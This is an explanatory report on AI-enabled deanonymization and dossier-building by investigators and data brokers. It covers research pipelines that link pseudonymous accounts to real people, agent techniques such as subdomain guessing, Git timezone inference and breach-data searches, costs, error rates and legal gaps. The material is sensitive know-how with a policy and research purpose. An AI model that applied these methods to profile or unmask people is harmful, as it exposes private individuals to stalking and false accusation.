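# Governing AI-enabled deanonymization and tracking by commercial investigators and data brokers

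## Who investigates people for money, and what does AI change?

Commercial investigators are paid to find people or gather information about them. They include private investigators, skip tracers, corporate intelligence firms and surveillance vendors. They buy much of their material from data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal data about people with whom they have no direct relationship. AI agents, programs built on large language models that can search the web and carry out long tasks on their own, can now do much of the desk work. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) compared such an agent with professional investigators on intrusive questions about consenting volunteers. The agent matched the professionals at an eighteenth of the cost.

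### The trade

Private investigators interview people, search court, public and online records, carry out surveillance, and write reports for clients, according to Vertical IQ's industry profile *Investigation and Background Checking*. They have no police powers. Most of their firms are tiny. In *Issue 12* (2026) of the American trade magazine Working PI, Jim Nanos, a New Jersey investigator who coaches others on running a business, guesses that as many as 90 percent are "mom & pop" operations, with one licensed investigator and a spouse or partner doing the office work. The magazine's publisher describes the trade in much the same way. One exception is Hodson P.I., which has more than 80 employees and works for law firms, insurers, municipalities and corporations.

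Debt collectors, bail agents and lawyers hire skip tracers to locate people who have moved away or do not want to be found. Corporate intelligence firms investigate their clients' business partners, rivals and opponents in lawsuits, and some of this work involves politics. *Inside the World of Private Investigators* (Albarracin Moya, 2025) describes investigators as an overlooked but crucial part of how power works in Washington.

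Surveillance vendors sell technology or monitoring rather than a detective's hours. One of them, Massive Blue, offers police departments AI-generated personas that start conversations with suspects by text message and on social media. 404 Media's *This College Protester Isn't Real, It's an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops* reported that the product had led to no known arrests by the summer before the article appeared.

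These businesses are not clearly separated, even on official lists. The Nebraska Secretary of State's *Active Private Detective Agency Licensees* (2026) lists local detectives alongside the employee-screening arm of the payroll company ADP and a firm called backgroundchecks.com. A licensed "detective agency" may therefore be a company that checks job applicants against databases and never follows anyone.

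### What the brokers sell

Anyone with a credit card can use a people-search site, a data broker that sells addresses, phone numbers and relatives' names to the general public. *A Close Up Look at the Consumer Data Broker Radaris* (Krebs, 2024) examines one large network of these sites. A typical Radaris report lists a person's current and past addresses, phone numbers, email addresses and registered web domains, along with the addresses and phone numbers of relatives and associates. A related site charged $34.99 a month to see results. These sites make customers promise not to use the reports to judge anyone for a loan, a job or a flat, because selling them for those purposes would bring the companies under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the US law on credit and background reports. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, imposed a $5.8 million penalty on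 two people-search companies, TruthFinder and Instant Checkmate, for allegedly selling reports for job and tenant screening anyway. It also alleged that they had told customers a person had a criminal or arrest record when the record was a traffic ticket. An AI agent that reads such a report can repeat the mistake in its own.

Professionals buy from restricted databases such as LexisNexis's Accurint and TransUnion's TLOxp, which add records that people-search sites generally cannot sell, including motor-vehicle records and identifying details from credit files. US statutes allow access to such records only for a permissible purpose, such as serving court papers or investigating fraud. Brokers are therefore expected to check who a customer is and why they want the data before giving access, a check the trade calls credentialing.

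Apps collect phone-location data, often for advertising, and brokers sell it attached to a device number with no name. Leaving out the name gives people very little protection. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that four points in space and time are enough to single out 95 percent of the people in a mobile phone dataset. Anyone who can see where a phone is at night and during working hours has a good chance of identifying its owner.

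Licence-plate records provide similar information about cars. Cameras on poles, police cars and repossession agents' vehicles photograph passing plates and record the place and time. Companies sell searches of these scans to lenders, insurers and investigators, who can then learn where a car is usually parked without following it.

Face search takes a photograph and returns other pictures of what appears to be the same person, with the pages they came from. It has begun to merge with other ways of investigating people. Lacsina (2026) reported in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* that Clearview AI, a face-search company best known for selling to police, was testing a tool that starts from a face match and looks for possible addresses, employers, aliases, associates and social media accounts.

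The agent that Paleka and colleagues built used only sources that anyone can query online. Investigators call this open-source intelligence (OSINT), which means investigation using sources that anyone can consult or buy.

### What clients want it for

Much of the demand for paid investigators is ordinary and useful. A lawsuit usually cannot go ahead until the defendant has received the court papers, so someone has to find the defendant's address. Insurers check whether claimants' injuries are real, families look for missing relatives, and executors look for heirs.

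Divorce work shows how the trade adapts. Working PI recounts that investigators made a steady living from proving adultery until California passed its no-fault divorce law in 1969 and other states followed. Clients no longer needed proof of misconduct to end a marriage, and began paying instead for evidence about hidden money and about whether a parent was fit to have custody. Such evidence can matter a great deal to the spouse or child on the weaker side.

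Journalists use the same methods. The Reuters Institute's *How BBC Eye built a multi-agent AI system* describes Haystack, a set of AI agents that a BBC documentary team built to sift ten thousand Russian social media posts for an investigation into nationalist vigilantes. Open-source specialists and reporters who knew Russia supervised the agents, which did work the team would not otherwise have had time to do.

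Writing rules for investigators is hard because the same search can be useful or harmful, depending on the client's purpose. A process server and a violent former partner both want someone's current home address. Clients can lie about their purpose, or believe it is legitimate when others would disagree. The mayor of Reno, Nevada, found a GPS tracker on her car. Robert Beadles, the political donor who had hired an investigator to look into her, said he was holding officials accountable.

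### Practical obscurity

Investigators identify anonymous people and compile dossiers on named people. Deanonymization means working out the real identity behind an anonymous or pseudonymous account or record. Lermen and colleagues describe it as two steps: build a profile of the unknown person from what they have written, then match the profile to a known identity. A dossier is a file of facts about one named person, so compiling one requires knowing who the person is. Someone who wants to know who runs an anonymous account and where that person lives has to deanonymize the account before compiling a dossier.

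For most people, the main protection against being investigated has been the expense. Justin Hodson, who runs an 80-person firm, told Working PI that its standard rate is $125 an hour, so four hours of surveillance costs $500. He said a client who budgets four hours cannot expect much for it, because the bill includes travel and preparation. Lawyers use the term "practical obscurity" for the privacy that results when scattered public facts are costly to find and combine.

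The phrase entered US freedom-of-information law through a case about the FBI. Journalists had asked for the "rap sheets" of people with alleged links to organised crime, including Charles Medico and his brothers. A rap sheet lists a person's arrests, charges, convictions and imprisonments across the country. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which brought the case and lost it, the suit began in 1979 and ended in the Supreme Court ten years later. Phillip and Samuel Medico died during the suit, and the FBI released their files, but it still refused to release the rap sheet of Charles, the last living brother. The journalists had a strong argument, because a reporter could have got the arrest information at local courthouses, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* notes. An appeals court had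 sided with them partly for that reason.

The Supreme Court disagreed in 1989, holding that the compilation mattered in its own right and that "a strong privacy interest inheres in the nondisclosure of compiled computerized information". Schulz writes in *U.S. Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* that details in criminal court records can be so hard to find that the law should recognise a privacy interest in keeping the compiled version from the public.

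The ruling is of limited use against a commercial investigator for two reasons. First, it concerns what a government agency must hand over under the Freedom of Information Act, so it does not stop a private person from building the same file by visiting every courthouse or sending software to every court's website. Second, the Court refused to consider the requester's identity or purpose. The Department of Justice's *Privacy Protection Under the Supreme Court's Reporters Committee Decision* (1989) told agencies to follow the maxim that "disclosure to one is disclosure to all". Credentialing works on the opposite principle, since the broker decides which customers may see the file based on who they are and why they want it.

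US courts have applied a "mosaic theory" to police surveillance. Recording all of a person's movements for a long period can amount to a search under the Fourth Amendment, even if passers-by could see each movement. The Fourth Amendment limits searches by the state, so it does not bind a private detective.

European law went further by applying the idea to a private company. In 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a man could have Google remove a 1998 newspaper notice about his debts from the results for his name. The notice was lawful and stayed online, but the court was concerned that the search engine let anyone who typed a name assemble a profile that would otherwise have been very hard to put together. The remedy covers only searches on the person's name, so an agent that tries a town, an occupation and a year might still find the notice.

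All these decisions assume that combining facts is hard and protect some of the resulting privacy, but do not require anyone to keep it hard. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) writes of internet surveillance in general that "what was once manual and individual has become bulk and mass." Data collection became bulk years ago, but until recently a person still had to work out what the collected facts showed about a particular individual. Lermen and colleagues note that skilled investigators reserved that effort for high-value targets. AI agents can now do this analysis at low cost.

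### How many investigators use AI

No good figure exists for AI use among private investigators. The 2026 Nationwide Survey for Private Investigators, which closed on January 31 with more than 360 responses, is the obvious source, but none of the 28 questions in its questionnaire, *2026 PI Survey Questions*, is about AI. Working PI did describe AI as a hot-button issue when it presented the results.

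The closest figure on AI use comes from digital forensics, a neighbouring trade. Forensic Focus' *Magnet Forensics Shares The 2026 State Of Enterprise DFIR Report* reports a survey of more than 360 private-sector digital-forensics staff, in which 68 percent said they use AI in their investigations, up from 20 percent in 2024. Magnet Forensics, which ran the survey, makes software for examining computers and phones. The respondents work with specialist software all day and Magnet sells it to them, so the share among one-person detective firms is probably lower. *Human judgment, AI speed*, a Thomson Reuters paper for corporate fraud and risk investigators, reports that almost 40 percent of professionals surveyed said their organisations use AI agents or plan to. That figure doesn't separate use from plans, and Thomson Reuters also sells AI tools.

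Private investigators seem so far to use AI mostly for clerical work. El Dorado Insurance's *Should a Private Investigator Use ChatGPT and Other AI Tools?* mentions summarising reports, organising notes and drafting interview questions. Training is spreading. Nanos teaches classes on ChatGPT, and The Sound of Pursuit, a trade podcast, has promoted a course on generative AI by Dean Beers, an investigator with more than 35 years' experience.

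The share of detectives using AI may matter less than it seems, because customers can research people without hiring a detective. Nyne, an AI company, offers a research briefing on "any person" in under 60 seconds. Nyne's *Intelligence Dossier* describes a briefing that covers career history, social media presence, "personality insights" and conversation strategies, which suggests it is meant for customers preparing for a sales call or a meeting. Customers enter a name, plus a company or city to distinguish between people with the same name.

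### A test case and three levels of control

A simplified version of such a service is useful for testing the law. Suppose a customer pays an online service for a dossier on a named person. The service has no investigator's licence. Its AI agent starts work only when the customer asks, reads only public pages, delivers the dossier and stores nothing.

Each detail of this example removes something that existing rules depend on. Licensing statutes cover people who investigate for hire, but here a program does the investigating. Data broker registration laws were written for companies with personal data to sell, and this company keeps no stock of it. Permissible-purpose rules apply to restricted records, which the agent doesn't use. Many privacy laws also have a public-information exemption, which excludes lawfully public data. Real services will usually be less clear-cut. Nyne, for instance,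 lists professional databases among its sources.

Someone could still intervene at three levels. One is the model the agent runs on, which an AI developer trained and often still hosts. The developer can train the model to refuse such requests or ban the account that makes them. These model-level controls reach every service built on that model, but the developer sees only the request and has to guess its purpose.

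The agent also needs data to read, and the websites, databases and search tools that hold or serve that data can restrict access to it. These platform-level controls include login walls, credentialing, and caps on how many pages one visitor can fetch. They work whichever model the agent uses, but they can also shut out journalists and process servers.

Practitioner-level controls apply to the investigator through a licence, a code of conduct or liability for harm. Licensing is partly a test of competence. The California Bureau of Security and Investigative Services, which licenses investigators in the state, commissioned a study of the tasks that managers of investigation firms must be able to perform on the day they get the licence. In the test case, it is unclear whether the company that runs the service, the engineer who built the agent or the customer who typed in the name would take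 the exam.

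## How does AI link an anonymous account to a real person?

A combination of a few ordinary details is often unique to one person. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, estimated from the 1990 US census that postal code, gender and full date of birth were probably enough to single out 87 percent of the population. Golle, in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the estimate with the 2000 census and got 63 percent. Sweeney also bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $20, which included each voter's name and the same three details. Hospital records released without names often contained those details too, so anyone with both files could match names to diagnoses.

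Tastes can be as revealing as birth dates. Netflix once published the film ratings of 500,000 subscribers, without their names, for a programming contest. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, matched some of those records to reviews on the Internet Movie Database (IMDb). Eight ratings, two of them completely wrong, were enough to single out 99 percent of the records, according to Schneier on Security's *Why "Anonymous" Data Sometimes Isn't* (2007). But singling out a record does not reveal its owner's name. According to an editor's note in KDnuggets (2007), a data-mining newsletter, the two researchers tried a few dozen IMDb users and found a strong match for only two. The work on phone locations, where four points were enough, is part of the same line of research.

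All these attacks needed a specialist to write a matching program for each dataset, and they needed data already arranged in columns, which forum posts lack. Lermen and colleagues think this is why pseudonymous accounts mostly escaped such attacks.

Language models have made specialists less necessary, because AI agents can match records from plain instructions, without the user having to program. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a pool of 1,000 Netflix records, using a few of one subscriber's ratings with errors added. With only two ratings, an agent running on GPT-5 picked the right record 79 percent of the time, compared with 56 to 60 percent for the original method. An agent running on Claude 4.5 did worse than the original method, at 53 percent.

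Ko and colleagues also tried search histories that AOL had released in 2006 with numbers in place of names. They selected 40 histories with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or unusual interests, and gave them to an agent with web access. In 10 cases, the agent found a name that the researchers could confirm. They chose these histories because they looked promising, so the result is weak evidence of how often the agent could identify an average AOL user.

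### Reading posts for clues

People reveal personal details in passing when they post online. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reads a pseudonymous user's posts in batches and keeps a running list of personal facts. One Reddit user, discussing which car to buy, worried about fitting into a Miata, a small sports car, which hinted at their height. The system collected an average of 86 facts on each of 250 Reddit users, including occupations, health conditions and relationships. It worked more than 120 times faster than human profilers and cost a fiftieth as much.

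Two of the researchers checked 1,000 of these inferences by hand. The system had rated 98 percent of them 4 or 5 out of 5 for confidence, and the researchers agreed with all of those. They did not know who the users were, so they could only judge whether the posts supported each inference. An inference that a user lives in Denver would pass this check even if the user had consistently lied about it.

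Du and colleagues left out the last step, matching the list of facts to a name, partly for ethical reasons. Lermen and colleagues automated that step in February 2026.

### The four stages

Lermen and colleagues built two systems, an agent that searches the open web and a pipeline that compares two lists of people in four stages. It is easier to see which part of the work the language model does in the pipeline. The pipeline's main test started from the LinkedIn profiles of 987 known people and tried to find each person's account among about 89,000 active accounts on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Investigators face this version of the problem when they have a name and want to know what that person writes under a pseudonym.

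In the first stage, extraction, a language model reads everything an account has posted and writes a short biography covering jobs, places, studies and interests. It does the same for the LinkedIn profile so that the two can be compared.

The second stage, search, uses embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. "Paediatric nurse in Leeds" and "works on a children's ward in West Yorkshire" share almost no words, but their embeddings would be close. A computer can compare lists of numbers very quickly, so it can go through all 89,000 biographies and keep the 100 nearest to the LinkedIn profile.

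In the third stage, reasoning, a cheap model reads those 100 and picks the most likely match, or none. A stronger model then examines the chosen pair closely. Unlike a similarity score, this stage can weigh evidence. In an invented example from Lermen and colleagues, the model chooses a film reviewer who praised the same actor in the same rooftop scene over one who gave a similar rating.

The fourth stage, calibration, attaches a confidence score to each proposed match. The attacker sets a cut-off and throws away everything below it.

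Recall and precision measure how well this works. Recall is the share of findable people whom the attacker correctly identifies, and precision is the share of the attacker's guesses that are right. A stricter cut-off for accepting a match usually raises precision and lowers recall, so a fair comparison fixes one and reports the other. At 45 percent recall and 99 percent precision, the attacker correctly identifies 45 of every 100 findable people, and about one guess in a hundred is wrong.

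The table gives the recall that Lermen and colleagues measured on the LinkedIn task as they added stages.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix-style matching on listed attributes | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search by embedding | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search, then brief reasoning | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| Search, then extended reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Embedding search is good at getting the right account onto the shortlist but poor at ranking it first. It is also poor at detecting when it has failed, so its recall falls sharply when 99 percent of its matches must be correct. Adding a reasoning step improves both. Longer reasoning makes no real difference if the attacker will accept one wrong guess in ten, but it helps noticeably if the limit is one in a hundred.

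In another test, Lermen and colleagues split the comment histories of 5,000 Reddit users in two, with a one-year gap between the halves, and tried to match them again. At 99 percent precision, embedding search alone matched 16 percent of the users, and letting a model choose from the 15 nearest candidates raised that to 20 percent. Calibration mattered most. A model compared the proposed matches two at a time to rank them from most to least plausible, which raised recall to 38 percent. That ranking needs a large batch of targets, so it would suit someone unmasking a whole forum better than a detective with a single target.

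Matching gets harder as the number of candidate accounts grows, but only gradually. On the LinkedIn task, recall at 90 percent precision fell from 68 percent with 1,000 candidate accounts to 55 percent with 89,000. Extrapolating from this trend, Lermen and colleagues estimate recall of about 45 percent with a million accounts.

### Searching the open web

Unlike the pipeline, the agent doesn't need a list of candidates, which somebody trying to identify an anonymous account usually lacks. Lermen and colleagues took 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, summarised what each had posted, and used a language model to strip out names, handles and personal web addresses. They gave the agent each summary and asked it to identify the person. The agent searched, compared sources and either gave a name or declined to.

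The AI system named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and named nobody for the other 80-odd, giving a recall of 67 percent and a precision of 90 percent. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. Justin Hodson's detective firm charges $125 an hour, so $4 would pay for less than two minutes of its time.

The agent lowers the cost of an investigation, but the researchers do not claim that it finds anything a good investigator would miss. They did not publish the prompts or the code. In CyberScoop's *LLMs are getting better at unmasking people online*, Daniel Paleka, one of the researchers, says "this security model is now broken" for people whose safety depends on nobody spending hours or days investigating them.

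Results were more uneven on Reddit, where the samples were small. Among 25 academics, the agent named 13 correctly and 5 wrongly. Among 36 people who had asked for career advice, it named 9 correctly and 1 wrongly, and gave no name for 26. The second group wrote mostly about software engineering in general, so the agent had few specifics to search for, such as an employer or a project.

*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), a later study, looked more closely at how such agents arrive at a name. It generated 822 artificial interviews, each based on public facts about a real person who had taken part in a question-and-answer session on Reddit. It then removed the names and asked 15 model set-ups to identify the interviewees. The five best were right 47 to 48 percent of the time. Some of these answers came from memory, since three models that anyone can download and run named 15 to 28 percent of the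 interviewees with web search switched off, presumably because their training data included pages about those people.

For the rest, the search engine was the bottleneck. The models identified the right person in 91 percent of cases where that person appeared anywhere in the search results, but even the best set-up found them only 53 percent of the time.

Hiding names in the text did little to prevent identification. Wen and Li took 143 interviews in which at least one set-up had identified the speaker and masked the named entities, as organisations commonly do before releasing such material. At least one of twelve set-ups still identified the speaker in 85 percent of them. A job description, a project and a span of years can identify someone even when the names are hidden.

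Results on the same 143 interviews suggest that this ability has grown quickly. Before any masking, GPT-4.1 mini, a small model released in April 2025, named 42 percent of the speakers with web search. GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, named 95 percent at its highest reasoning setting. Lermen and colleagues used models from around the end of 2025, so their agent would probably do better with current models.

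### Why the test accounts were easier than real ones

Researchers can score an attack only on people who have made their identities public. The 338 Hacker News users had linked to their LinkedIn profiles from their own pages, so they had no reason to be careful about mentioning an employer or home town in a comment. Removing the links left such details in place, and Lermen and colleagues deliberately kept institutions, demographics, interests and coworkers' names. They say these profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts.

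Splitting one person's history avoids that bias but introduces another, because two halves of the same account tend to resemble each other. A person with a professional account and a secret one may write about quite different things in each.

Lermen and colleagues came closer to that situation with film discussions. They split each of 9,781 Reddit users into two accounts, one with what the user had written in the main film forum and one with what they had written in smaller film forums, and kept only the film reviews. At 99 percent precision, recall was 2.8 percent, but the old Netflix-style method found nobody.

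In the film test, users were also easier to match if they had discussed more films. At 90 percent precision, the pipeline matched 3 percent of users who had discussed one film in both places and 48 percent of those who had discussed ten or more. An account that posts rarely and on one subject is therefore still fairly safe, at least from this method, but the risk is much higher for an account with years of posts on many subjects.

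The best evidence on people who really were anonymous comes from redacted interviews released by Anthropic, an AI developer, in which an AI system asked 125 scientists how they used AI. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. The agent proposed names for 11 of them. The researchers checked the names by hand, found that two did not fit the transcript, and judged the other nine correct. Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm those nine. Scientists are also unusually easy to identify, because a description of a research project often leads to a published paper with the author's name on it.

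Wen and Li went through all 1,250 interviews, most of them with people in ordinary jobs, and found 43 matches (3.4 percent) that held up after several rounds of checking. They used a small model, so a stronger one might find more. Even so, 3.4 percent is far below 67 percent, and it is probably the better guide to how often an agent would identify a stranger who has said a moderate amount about their work.

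### Why 90 percent precision can mean 47 percent

The easy test accounts inflate both recall and precision, and the inflated precision matters more to anyone who might be wrongly named. Precision is inflated because the agent could in principle find the owner of every one of the 338 Hacker News accounts. Most anonymous accounts probably can't be matched to their owners, who have said too little or have no public profile.

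Suppose an investigator runs the agent on 1,000 accounts, and only 100 of them have a findable owner. Suppose too that the agent correctly names 67 of those 100, the same rate as in the test. In the test it also gave a wrong name for 25 of 338 accounts, or 7.4 percent. At that rate, it would give 74 wrong names across the 1,000 accounts. The investigator would then have 141 names, of which 67 are right. Precision would fall from 90 percent to about 47 percent because a smaller share of the accounts has a findable owner than in the test.

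Lermen and colleagues give the general formula. Let p be the share of accounts with an owner to find, R the recall, W the share of those findable accounts that get a wrong name, and U the share of the unfindable accounts that get any name at all. Then:

precision = pR / (pR + pW + (1 − p)U)

The example sets p at 0.1, R at 0.67, and both W and U at 0.074. U is an assumption because the Hacker News test had no unfindable accounts from which to measure it. When p is small, precision depends heavily on U. If the agent named a wrong person for only 1 percent of accounts, findable or not, precision would be 87 percent.

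Lermen and colleagues argue that a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to make more wrong guesses on an average profile than on a test profile. This is plausible for thin profiles, where a sensible agent declines to answer, as the one in the study mostly did with the Reddit career posts. It is less convincing for detailed profiles whose owners have no public presence. For example, if a cardiologist in a mid-sized city has no web page but a colleague does, most of the clues will fit the colleague.

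The pipeline was easier to test on this point because the researchers could add 5,000 Reddit users who had no match in the pool. They report that, with a strict enough cut-off, it would still find about 9 percent of the findable users at 90 percent precision even if only one account in 10,000 had a match. At those odds, 90 percent precision allows about one wrong name per million accounts, and a sample of 5,000 is too small to show an error rate that low. A single wrong name among the 5,000 would have put precision below 5 percent. The result is good evidence that some people are so distinctive that the pipeline can match them with near certainty, but weak evidence about how many innocent people a search of a whole platform would name.

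Paid investigators often start with better odds than this. A company that wants to know which of its 100 employees runs an account criticising it has a short list and some reason to think the author is on it. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90 percent precision was 82 percent with 100 candidates. But if the author is a former employee or an employee's spouse, the method may wrongly identify whichever of the 100 matches best.

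Confidence scores help considerably if the person using the agent pays attention to them. For the six strongest set-ups with web search, Wen and Li found that 18 to 45 percent of all the names offered were right, compared with 89 to 97 percent of those the model marked as high-confidence. However, every interview in that test had a real person behind it to find, and the cut-off that worked for one model did not always work for another. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 97 percent of the time when it marked its confidence as very high, but 44 percent of the time when it marked it as high.

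Wen and Li found that when the right person appeared in the search results but the model did not choose them, it named another specific, real person 82 percent of the time. A client who then orders a dossier from an agent like the one Paleka and colleagues built could receive an accurate file, with a home address, on someone who never wrote the posts.

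## How does an AI agent compare with a professional investigator?

The account-linking pipeline that Lermen and colleagues built produces a name, while the agent that Paleka and colleagues described in December 2026 starts from a name and tries to find out everything else about the person. Three researchers worked on both.

*Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (Antipov, 2026), a report for a Russian security news site, describes how the agent works. The user gives it a name and a detail that distinguishes the person from others with the same name. The agent then chooses its own searches, compares the results, tests its guesses against further sources and writes the dossier, with almost no help from an operator. It reads social networks, public registers, websites and photographs, and it queries commercial databases, including services that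 search data from past breaches. It has no access to closed government or company systems.

The researchers' phrase "sources that anyone can query online" therefore covers more than public web pages. A breach-search service can show that an old username and an email address belonged to the same account, a link that may not appear on any web page. The service in the test case reads only public pages, so it would probably find less for the same money.

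### Eighty-eight questions about seven people

Paleka and colleagues hired three professional investigators, at an average of $72 an hour, to answer 88 questions about seven volunteers, on topics such as family ties, romantic relationships and where the person lived. The investigators could use their usual tools, including paid databases and AI services. They answered 55 percent of the questions correctly. Each investigation took about four hours and cost $284 on average.

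The agent reached the same score for $16. With an average budget of $70, it answered 78 percent correctly. According to Antipov, it also answered 15 questions that none of the three investigators could answer.

The agent's cost advantage shrinks as it spends more. With 12 to 13 questions per volunteer, a score of 55 percent means about seven correct answers, which cost about $41 each from an investigator and $2.30 each from the agent. Raising the agent's budget from $16 to $70 brought its score to 78 percent, or about three more correct answers at nearly $19 each. The eighteenfold saving applies only at 55 percent. The investigators stopped after four hours, so nobody knows what they would have charged to reach 78 percent, or whether they could have.

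The study also covered only seven subjects. The margin of error for 88 questions would be about ten percentage points if they were independent, but it is probably wider because questions about one person tend to succeed or fail together. A search will find most of the answers about someone with a rare surname and talkative relatives, but may find hardly any about someone called John Smith. The 23-point gap is large enough that the agent probably outperformed a four-hour search, though the true gap could be much smaller or larger.

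The comparison also depends on the choice of investigators. Their rate of $72 an hour is well below the $125 that Justin Hodson's firm charges, and a more expensive investigator might have found more in the same time. But four hours at Hodson's rate would cost 31 times what the agent cost, so the investigator would have to do much better to justify the price.

The most serious limit of the comparison is that it covers only desk research, which is one part of an investigator's job. The investigators could not interview witnesses, visit places or use some records that exist only offline, which excludes much of what clients hire detectives to do. To find out whether someone still lives at an address, an investigator can normally knock on a neighbour's door or watch who leaves in the morning, while the agent has to infer the answer from records that may be a year old. A process server also still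 has to deliver legal papers in person.

Finally, the $284 fee covered an investigator's overheads and profit, while the $16 was only the cost of running the agent. A company selling the agent's work would have its own overheads and profit to cover, and might also pay somebody to check the answers. Adding an hour of an investigator's time would bring the $16 to $88, still less than a third of $284. An investigator who has the agent do the first search and then makes the phone calls may do better than either alone, and this seems the most likely way for investigators to use such a tool.

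### The dossiers

In the other half of the study, the agent worked without a list of questions and wrote full dossiers on about 140 volunteers, who had agreed to this in advance. The average dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100. The 89 volunteers who read theirs in full and answered a questionnaire rated the dossiers' accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average. About 80 percent came across at least one fact they considered extremely hard to find. The median volunteer was surprised by 11 findings.

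Paleka and colleagues also asked the volunteers how long a person would need to compile the same material. The median answer was 30 hours, and 12 percent doubted that a specialist could do it at all. The volunteers were not investigators, so their answers are guesses, but the contest suggests a similar figure. If $16 of agent use matches four hours of an investigator's work, $100 matches about 25 hours. That probably overestimates the agent, since its later findings cost more than its first.

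About 50 of the volunteers did not complete the review. They may have been bored by thin dossiers or upset by full ones, so the averages could be too high or too low. People who agree to be investigated may also have less to hide than those who would refuse.

### How fragments become secrets

The agent uncovered one volunteer's affair by working out the dates of the volunteer's relationships with a former and a current partner, which overlapped. The volunteer confirmed the affair and had believed it was well hidden, according to a Chinese account of the study, 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026).

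An agent can discover an affair this way from dates alone. For example, a friend's holiday album might show a couple together in June, while an anniversary post years later dates one partner's relationship with someone else from that March. Neither post is embarrassing by itself, and the people who posted them had no reason to think about each other's posts. A person who happened to see both would have to remember the dates and care enough to compare them, whereas an agent compares dates routinely.

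Another volunteer's dossier included a home address that, as far as the volunteer knew, was not online, so the volunteer concluded that the agent must have deduced it. Paleka and colleagues report that the agent sometimes went beyond web search.

The first is guessing subdomains. A subdomain is the word in front of a website's main name, such as "mail" or "photos". A page there may have no links to it, so search engines never list it, but a program can try thousands of likely words and see which ones work. Someone who set up a private photo page years ago and told only their family about it may have left it open to discovery this way.

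The second uses Git, which most programmers use to track changes to their code. Git records the time of each change and the difference between the programmer's clock and universal time. A few years of public code can therefore show which time zone a programmer worked in, and roughly when they moved or travelled. A time zone is much less precise than an address, but the agent can use it to work out which of two people with the same name it is looking at, or which of two cities in an old profile is the current one.

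Some of the most sensitive findings concerned relatives. The agent discovered that one volunteer's father had gone missing years earlier, which most of the volunteer's friends did not know. It also found that another volunteer had a relative who was a senior military officer, and that a third had a relative in a psychiatric institution. Antipov notes that some of the unexpected findings came from what relatives and acquaintances had left online. People cannot protect themselves against this by being careful about their own posts. Only the third volunteer, not the relative in the institution, had signed a consent form.

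Planting false information seems to be a weak defence, at least when done mildly. With one volunteer's help, the researchers tried several decoys. The volunteer thanked an invented girlfriend in a paper's acknowledgements, changed a birth year and home town on a social network, and shifted the dates of an internship on LinkedIn. The agent compared these with other sources and noted in its dossier that the subject was deliberately obscuring some details in a light way. Only the invented girlfriend had any effect, and she made the agent use about 5 percent more of its budget. This was one person, and a more thorough effort might work better. But a failed decoy leaves the subject worse off than before, because the client learns that the person is hiding something.

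Of the volunteers who answered the questionnaire, 27 percent thought the information in their dossier could seriously harm them or people close to them. 爱范儿 reports that 42 percent thought AI assistants should usually refuse to profile people, while 14 percent thought they should usually help.

### What 10,000 investigations would cost

The table shows each price multiplied by 10,000 people, about the size of a large company's workforce or a small town. The last row is based on the volunteers' estimate of 30 hours, charged at the investigators' average rate.

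| What the client buys | Per person | 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, 55% of questions right | $16 | $160,000 |
| Agent, 78% of questions right | $70 | $700,000 |
| Agent, full dossier | $100 | $1 million |
| Investigator, 55% of questions right | $284 | $2.84 million |
| Investigator, 30 hours | $2,160 | $21.6 million |

Spending four hours on each of 10,000 people would take 40,000 hours, or about 20 investigators working for a year. Before AI agents existed, a rich client could have paid $2.84 million for this work, but finding the staff would have been harder, and any of them might have refused the job or told a journalist. With AI agents, the client can run many copies at once, and few people need to know.

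Reading the results is the next obstacle. Ten thousand dossiers of 12,800 words each contain 128 million words, which would take one person more than four working years to read at 250 words a minute. A client who orders that many will probably have another program read them and pick out, for example, everyone with debts or an affair. A person might then see a dossier only after the program has marked its subject as a problem.

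### What a 3 percent error rate means

Almost 97 percent of the volunteers found at least one mistake in their dossier. The researchers went through 20 of the dossiers in detail and found that about 3 percent of the statements were false. They could not determine whether another 2 percent or so were true.

These figures are consistent with each other. If each statement independently has a 3 percent chance of being false, a dossier with 100 statements has about a 5 percent chance of containing no mistakes, and one with 115 has a 3 percent chance. A 12,800-word document contains at least 115 statements, so nearly every long dossier will contain a false statement about its subject.

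Most of the mistakes are minor. In one case, the agent mistook a Facebook page made by a family for its cat for the profile of the volunteer's sister. In another, it wrongly accused a volunteer of exaggerating their achievements, and the volunteer said that such an accusation could end a career. 爱范儿 reports that assessors judged that 13 percent of the false statements they examined could cause significant harm.

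Suppose a dossier contains 250 statements, or about one for every 50 words. On average, seven or eight of them will be false, and about one of those will be seriously harmful. Across 10,000 dossiers, that makes 75,000 false statements, nearly 10,000 of them seriously harmful. The number of statements is an assumption, and the 13 percent share of false statements that are seriously harmful comes from a small sample, so the totals could easily be half or twice as large.

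The average error rate also doesn't show which statements are wrong. Most of a dossier consists of facts such as employers and degrees, which the agent can copy from a page. A client who orders a dossier to learn somebody's secrets wants claims about things like an affair or an estranged parent, but these are more often inferences and are probably wrong more often. If 230 of the 250 statements were routine and 2 percent of those were false, 15 percent of the other 20 could be false and the overall rate would still be about 3 percent.

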